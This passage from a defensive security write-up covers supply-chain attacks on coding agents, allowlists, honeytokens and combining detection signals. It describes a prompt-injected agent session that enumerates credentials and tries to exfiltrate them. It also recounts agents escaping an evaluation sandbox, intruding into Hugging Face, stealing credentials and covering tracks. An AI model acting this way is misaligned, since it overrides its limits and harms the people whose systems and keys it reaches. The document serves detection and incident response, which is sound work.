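A stricter policy could also require that a release come from the project's main branch. This might have stopped the Red Hat packages, which the attackers built from temporary branches. It wouldn't have stopped `keyv` or `dforge-mcp`, where the attackers could push to the main branch directly. Valid provenance is therefore only weak evidence that a package is safe, though missing or unexpected provenance is still a good reason to refuse one.

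### The trusted-publishing flaw

A flaw that became public in October 2026 also undermined provenance. Trusted publishing is an npm feature that lets a project publish from a chosen GitHub repository without storing a long-lived password. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified the repository by its name, not by the permanent number GitHub assigns to it. If the owner renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could take the old name and gain the right to publish.

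Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports Bloom's count of more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they have over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw applied only if the project had never published from that repository.

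Bloom demonstrated the takeover on a package of its own. Whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack is unknown.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. New trusted-publishing settings now expire after 48 hours unless the project publishes something. The first successful release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether this also applies to projects that had published before the change. Bloom says that npm's equivalent feature for GitLab has the same weakness.

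A list of exact versions would have blocked a hijacked release here, as in the TanStack attack. A provenance check would have been less reliable, since a package from a hijacked repository also has a valid signature. Bloom hasn't published the names of the affected packages, so a team can't remove them from its list. Help Net Security suggests checking that the provenance names the repository the project should come from. But if the policy still contains the project's old repository name, the attacker's repository will match it. Where the provenance includes the permanent number, the registry should compare that instead.

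### Skills, plugins and tool servers

Agents also load skills, plugins and connections to tool servers, often from sources outside any package registry. Red Hat (2026) points out that Claude Code plugins inherit all the user's permissions, and that someone who reinstalls a plugin may get whatever is in its repository at the time. A skill can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a tool server, even though the user approved only the first install.

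The same kind of list can cover these add-ons:

| Add-on | What to list | What the list can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A hash of every file in its folder | Web pages or scripts that the skill tells the agent to fetch |
| Plugin | The exact commit and a hash of its files | Whatever its commands download later |
| Tool server on the developer's machine | The package version and its hash | What the server fetches while running |
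| Tool server run by another company | The address and the permitted tools | Changes to the code behind that address |

A common format would make such lists easier to maintain. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published one, Agent Plugins 1.0, in August 2026. It packages skills and tool-server settings in a single directory, which a registry could hash as a unit. But a matching hash only proves that the files haven't changed since the review, so the review itself has to catch malicious files. The same article describes a test of 2,826 malicious skill files, which succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code.

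Some plugin marketplaces let teams pin a plugin to a reviewed commit, one exact version of its code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (Nevo, Granat and Hoffman, September 2026) showed that this protection could fail in four major coding agents. The agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared correct.

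Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the replacement could reach existing users without any action from them. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports fixes in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not fixed GitHub Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

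According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own site prevents the trick. The researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because the agent fetches the code after the marketplace has approved it. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says neither was affected. Its technical argument is still persuasive, because a list of approved commits is useless if nobody checks what the agent downloaded.

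The remedy is to hash the files after they arrive. samy-blog presents Seal, a simple tool that records a hash for every file in a reviewed plugin and checks the files against those hashes before the agent loads the plugin. It detects a replaced file even if the agent's own check failed. Seal's list of hashes needs the same protection as `package.json`, because an attacker who could change both the plugin and the list would escape detection.

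### What the allowlist catches and what it costs

How many of the five kinds of unapproved install the registry stops depends mainly on whether the team lists names or exact versions.

| Problem | List of names | List of exact versions and hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | Refused | Refused |
| Version outside the lockfile | Served | Refused, unless the list permits it for another project |
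| Unlisted source | Refused if the network blocks other routes | The same |
| Content that doesn't match its hash | Served, though the package manager may stop | Refused |
| Release too recent | Served unless there is a waiting period | Refused until somebody approves it |

Neither kind of list catches an approved version that was malicious all along, or software that doesn't come through a package registry. The Nx Console malware, for example, never passed through one. A script from the web can also avoid the registry unless the network blocks it.

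A company's own packages are another gap, because allowlists normally permit them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over a session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious PyPI package. An allowlist would probably have stopped that first install. But the malware later infected a package in the company's namespace, which caused a second infection. An allowlist that permitted internal packages would not have blocked that package.

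Attackers can also target the registry itself. Isaac Evans, who runs Semgrep, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers will turn to private registries as public ones become harder to abuse. An incident in July 2026 involved an exploited registry proxy.

The burden on honest users is harder to estimate because no published study seems to measure how many legitimate installs an allowlist refuses, how long approvals take or how often developers work around it. The closest figures are counts of installs. Bloom estimates from its own customers that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) also gives two to three direct installs a day for developer machines, or fewer than 100 a month. The two figures agree only if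 the daily one is for each agent, since developers' machines often run five or more.

If 100 developers' machines each made 350 installs a month, the registry would receive 35,000 requests. Assuming it refused 1% of them, the team would have 350 refusals to handle each month, which would take about 58 hours at ten minutes each. Many refusals would involve the same package, so one approval could settle several, but the first developer to request the package would still have to wait.

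Quick approval matters for security because people who wait days for a harmless library will look for ways around the registry. A refused install can automatically open an approval request that lists the package's age, dependencies, scripts and provenance, and where its name first appeared. A reviewer can then approve one version for one project within minutes and decide later whether to allow the package more widely. The reviewer should rely on those facts, not on the agent's explanation, and the agent's login must not be able to approve anything.

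## From separate signals to an alert worth investigating

A refused package install is weak evidence that someone has hijacked a session, and so is a credential search after the agent reads a web page. A session with both signals deserves more attention than a session with one, and the rarer the combination is in uncompromised sessions, the more attention it deserves.

### Multiplying the odds

If one session in 10,000 is compromised, the rate assumed in the base-rate calculation, the odds of compromise are 1 to 9,999. Each signal multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, the share of compromised sessions that produce the signal divided by the share of honest sessions that do.

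The ratios used here are invented. Suppose that half of compromised sessions include credential enumeration after an external retrieval, compared with 1% of honest ones. That gives a ratio of 50. Suppose also that the registry refuses an install in 40% of compromised sessions and 2% of honest ones, which gives a ratio of 20. If the signals are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 50\times 20=\frac{1{,}000}{9{,}999},$$

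or a probability of about 9%.

Another signal is the use of a honeytoken, a fake credential planted so that any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Uncompromised sessions almost never use one, so we can assume a ratio of 10,000 for this signal.

| Evidence | Odds of compromise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Enumeration after retrieval | 50 to 9,999 | 0.5% |
| Enumeration and a registry refusal, if independent | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |
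| The same two, if honest deployments often produce both | 100 to 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent signals and use of a honeytoken | 10,000,000 to 9,999 | 99.9% |

### When two signals have the same cause

The fourth row shows how easily the calculation can go wrong. The legitimate deployment described earlier would produce both signals if the allowlist didn't include Amazon's software kit. A session that enumerated credentials is probably a deployment, so a refused install is less surprising there.

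The second ratio should therefore compare only sessions that already have the first signal. Writing $E$ for enumeration, $R$ for a refusal, $C$ for a compromised session and $H$ for an honest one, it is

$$\frac{P(R\mid E,C)}{P(R\mid E,H)}.$$

Among 100,000 sessions, 10 of them compromised, about 1,000 honest sessions enumerate credentials. If 2% of those also have a refusal, 20 honest sessions show both signals. If 20% do, 200 show both. Two of the ten compromised sessions show both in either case. The increase from 20 to 200 honest sessions therefore lowers the second signal's ratio from 20 to 2 and the probability of compromise from 9% to 1%. At ten minutes per alert, it also raises the time needed to find those two attacks from about four hours to 34.

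A team can check whether two signals are independent by counting how often they occur together in honest sessions. At these rates, independent signals would occur together in about two of 10,000 honest sessions. If the team finds 20, it shouldn't multiply the two ratios. It could also calculate separate ratios for deployments and build repairs. If agents enumerate credentials in a quarter of honest deployments, the ratio for enumeration is only 2 during a deployment, even though it may be well above 50 during a build repair.

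Dependence between the two signals can also strengthen the evidence. If a common attack always searches for keys and then installs a package, compromised sessions will show both signals more often than the product of their separate rates. But a team usually has few confirmed attacks to count, so it can estimate this overlap much less reliably than the overlap among honest sessions.

Some signals are the same event recorded twice. At step 5 of the example session, opening `~/.aws/credentials` would set off both Arize's off-tree monitor and Elastic's rule for sensitive files. The second alert confirms that the read happened but adds almost no information about why it happened.

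However, requiring both signals misses eight of the ten attacks in this example. A team should therefore keep single signals in the log and use combinations to decide what to investigate first.

### Planting a key that nobody should use

Arize suggests putting a fake AWS or Anthropic key in a file such as `~/.aws/credentials`. Other sensible places are a project's `.env` file, `~/.npmrc` and the environment variables of a build job. A credential search covers these places, so a thief who copies everything will take the fake key too.

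The key has to come from a real service that reports attempts to use it, and it typically belongs to an empty account with no permissions. AWS would reject a made-up key without telling the team. Each machine should have its own key, because an alarm from a shared one wouldn't show where the theft happened. A harness could also create a new key for each session.

Honeytokens work across all three places where evidence arises because the alarm doesn't depend on how the thief read the file. An attempt to use the key appears in the cloud service's log whether a hijacked agent or a malicious extension took it. Arize notes that a honeytoken could therefore have detected the Nx Console theft.

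However, the alarm comes only when somebody tries the fake key, and by then the real keys from the same file have already been stolen. The delay could be seconds if the malware tests keys as it finds them, as TrapDoor's script did, or months if the thief sells them first. A thief who takes only an SSH key may never try the fake one, so the lack of an alert isn't evidence that a machine is safe.

Arize also claims that nothing legitimate ever touches a honeytoken, which is too strong for machines with coding agents. In the honest deployment, the agent would read the fake key along with the real ones, so the team should alert when somebody uses the key, not when an agent reads it. The fake key also needs a profile name that no project refers to, because an honest deployment may use a profile named `default` by mistake.

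Even use of the key isn't proof of compromise. A security scanner may test every key it finds, and an agent whose login fails may try the next profile in the file. With the invented ratio of 10,000, use of a honeytoken alone raises the probability of compromise from 1 in 10,000 to about 50%. When the two earlier signals are also present, the conclusion depends less on the exact ratio. If the true ratio were 1,000, the probability would still be 99%, or 91% if honest deployments often produce the first two signals together.

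### The Hugging Face intrusion as a detection case

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. For Hugging Face this was an intrusion with many weak signals, even though no outsider had hijacked the agents. Both companies have described how they detected it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in security records with exposing the intrusion by correlating those signals. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each early probe was too weak to reach the threshold for escalation. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

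This is a good example of combining evidence in practice, but it doesn't include a detection rate. Hugging Face hasn't published which signals the model combined, how many false alarms it usually raises, or how long the first signal went unattended. Most of the activity inside its systems took place over a weekend. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the earlier response was too slow.

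Repeated signals can mislead this kind of triage because thousands of retries by one agent are not independent evidence. A model given a long list of these retries may become overconfident for the same reason as a team that multiplies ratios as if dependent signals were independent.

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the company's account quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Many of the records came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face recovered from an outside code sandbox the agents had taken over. The company matched these with its own records from the dataset processing machines and the service's API. Most victims wouldn't have the attacker's logs, so their reconstructions would probably be less complete.

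The actions also weren't spread evenly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives these daily counts:

| Date in July 2026 | Reconstructed actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's computing clusters |
| 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
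| 13 | 1,130 | Taking data, keeping access and cleaning up |

Most actions failed, and the successful path was hard to find among them. Language models helped decode the commands, rebuild the timeline and list the exposed credentials. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's attack data from an attacker's request. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Other teams should choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

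### Signs of an agent, and signs of an attack

Hugging Face's responders noticed that the intruder didn't behave like a careful human. Elastic lists the signs they described:

- It repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds.
- It followed skilled technical steps with malformed or pointless commands.
- It took inefficient routes that a person would be unlikely to choose.
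- Its searches contained terms from the benchmark, which revealed its goal.
- It produced a lot of incoherent text and left encryption keys behind.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also includes parallel execution and invented artefacts in the logs.

These signs help to identify an agent, but most of them don't show that it is compromised, because an uncompromised coding agent also retries commands and makes strange mistakes. On a developer's laptop, the signs may have a likelihood ratio close to 1, but on a production server where no agent should be running, they would be strong evidence of an intruder. Elastic sensibly recommends using them as context, not as a reason to block a process.

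### Alarms that OpenAI explained away

OpenAI had warnings on its side too. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal registry proxy, the service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 that describes three alerts:

| Date | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep of the internal network for open services | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop the run |
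| 5 July | An outage, followed by the discovery of an unauthorised administrator account | Took the affected service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to systems that manage identities and permissions | Investigated and stopped the evaluations |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the June alert among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The responders did investigate it, and they found that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages. But a hacking test gives agents an obvious reason to scan a network, just as a deployment gives them a reason to read an AWS key. Even with that reason, the agents could have been scanning systems that weren't part of the test.

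Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same account and one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation. These matches were much stronger evidence that the two companies' investigations were connected than similar behaviour would have been.

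OpenAI's agents tested credentials they found and told each other which ones worked, so a honeytoken, such as a fake cloud key on one of Hugging Face's processing machines, would probably have raised an alarm while the intrusion was under way. Lee argues that agents can't easily tell real credentials from fake ones, and recommends planting fake registries and computing clusters as well. OpenAI is now adding tripwires based on deception.

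OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this judgement in hindsight, and it doesn't report how often the system would have paged the team about harmless runs.

### Alerting on outcomes under approved agents

In its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic argues that security teams that get too many alerts from coding agents should not exempt an approved agent and everything it starts. It recommends keeping alerts for a few outcomes even when the parent process is an approved agent, and reducing alerts for routine activity such as repeated package installs on build machines.

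The argument is persuasive because an attack can change what a program does after it has been approved. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the attacker's commands ran inside a legitimate data-processing service. In the example session, the hijacked agent is the one the company approved. An exemption for either program would also have covered the attack.

Elastic names rules for each outcome, such as these:

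| Outcome | One of Elastic's rules | Honest work that could match it |
|---|---|---|
| A program collects secrets | *Multi-Value Secret Searching via Grep* | An agent looks for the setting behind a failed login |
| Somebody uses a stolen credential | *AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses* | A developer moves from the office to a home network |
| An agent contacts an unusual destination | *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* | The team starts using a new test server |
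| A service starts an unexpected program | *Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server* | An administrator runs a maintenance script |

The last column shows that the word "outcome" can overstate how close an event is to harm. Reading a key is a step towards harm, but uncompromised agents often do it. Using the key from an unfamiliar network is closer to actual harm and should usually have a higher likelihood ratio. A team shouldn't give all four outcomes the same priority.

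Tuning down install alerts is reasonable if a registry already checks packages against an allowlist. Without that check, tuning them down could hide step 6 of the example. Elastic recommends tuning by process lineage, meaning the chain of programs that started a process. A team could ignore an agent starting npm on a build machine but still raise an alert when a package's install script opens a key file or contacts a new host.

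Elastic sells the product that runs these rules, and its evidence doesn't show how well they work. Its analysts matched the published stages of the intrusion to existing rules, then replayed the incident through one of Elastic's tools using mock data. They don't report a detection rate, a false positive rate or the number of alerts an ordinary team would get. They also say they don't claim to cover every variation the agents tried, or agents built to evade the rules.

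A team can estimate a rule's likelihood ratio by running the rule for a few weeks without blocking anything and then staging attacks on a test machine. If the rule fires in 80% of the staged attacks and 4% of normal sessions, its likelihood ratio is 20. That estimate will be too high if real attackers are more careful than the people who staged the tests.

### Handling the example session

For the example session, the team should log every signal under the session's identifier, including those too weak to trigger an alert. The causal record already links the actions to their possible sources. The team also needs the registry's decision and a list of the honeytokens on the machine.

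Blocking can start well before anyone is sure that the session is compromised:

| Point in the session | Automatic response | Does it page a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4: the agent lists two key folders | Ask the user before opening any key, and explain which folders the agent listed | No |
| Step 6: the agent requests `build-fix-helper` | Refuse the package and pause the session | No, but a reviewer sees it the same day |
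| Step 7: the agent tries to send data to a new host | Block the connection if the session has opened a key | Yes, if the data includes a key or the agent tries another route |
| Later: somebody uses the honeytoken | Isolate the machine and stop its agent sessions | Yes, at any hour |

The user's answer at step 4 may show whether the search was legitimate. If she can't explain the search, the harness should keep blocking access to the keys. The harness itself has to ask her, because a hijacked agent could describe the search misleadingly.

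An alert that pages someone also needs a deadline for a decision. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule suits coding agents because pausing one session rarely does much damage, and without a deadline, a person who is unsure might let the session continue.

Suppose the team pages someone because the honeytoken was used. The investigation should take this order:

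1. **Preserve the logs.** The investigator copies the trace, the host records and the registry log, and saves the text of the fetched page, since its owner may change it. Isolating the machine from the network is better than switching it off, which would erase its memory. If the logs already go to a separate server, this takes only minutes and shouldn't delay the next step.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** This covers every secret that the agent or its child processes could have read, not just the one that raised the alarm. The team should issue replacements from a clean machine, because malware on the old one could steal those too. It also needs to replace any keys that can create new credentials. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.
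3. **Find the injected source.** The investigator works backwards from the credential search to the page, file or tool result that prompted it. If the team cleans the machine but leaves that source in place, the next agent to read it may do the same thing.
4. **Search other sessions for it.** The team looks for the page's address, distinctive phrases from its hidden text, the package name and the destination. The search should include saved notes, standing instructions and sessions from before the alert.

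The last search changes how the team should interpret its old alerts. Suppose half of the sessions that read the malicious page turned out to be compromised. The odds that another session that read it is compromised then start at 1 to 1, and credential enumeration, with a likelihood ratio of 50, would raise the probability of compromise to 98%. For an ordinary session, the same signal gave 0.5%. An alert that a reviewer reasonably dismissed last week may therefore now justify revoking another developer's keys.
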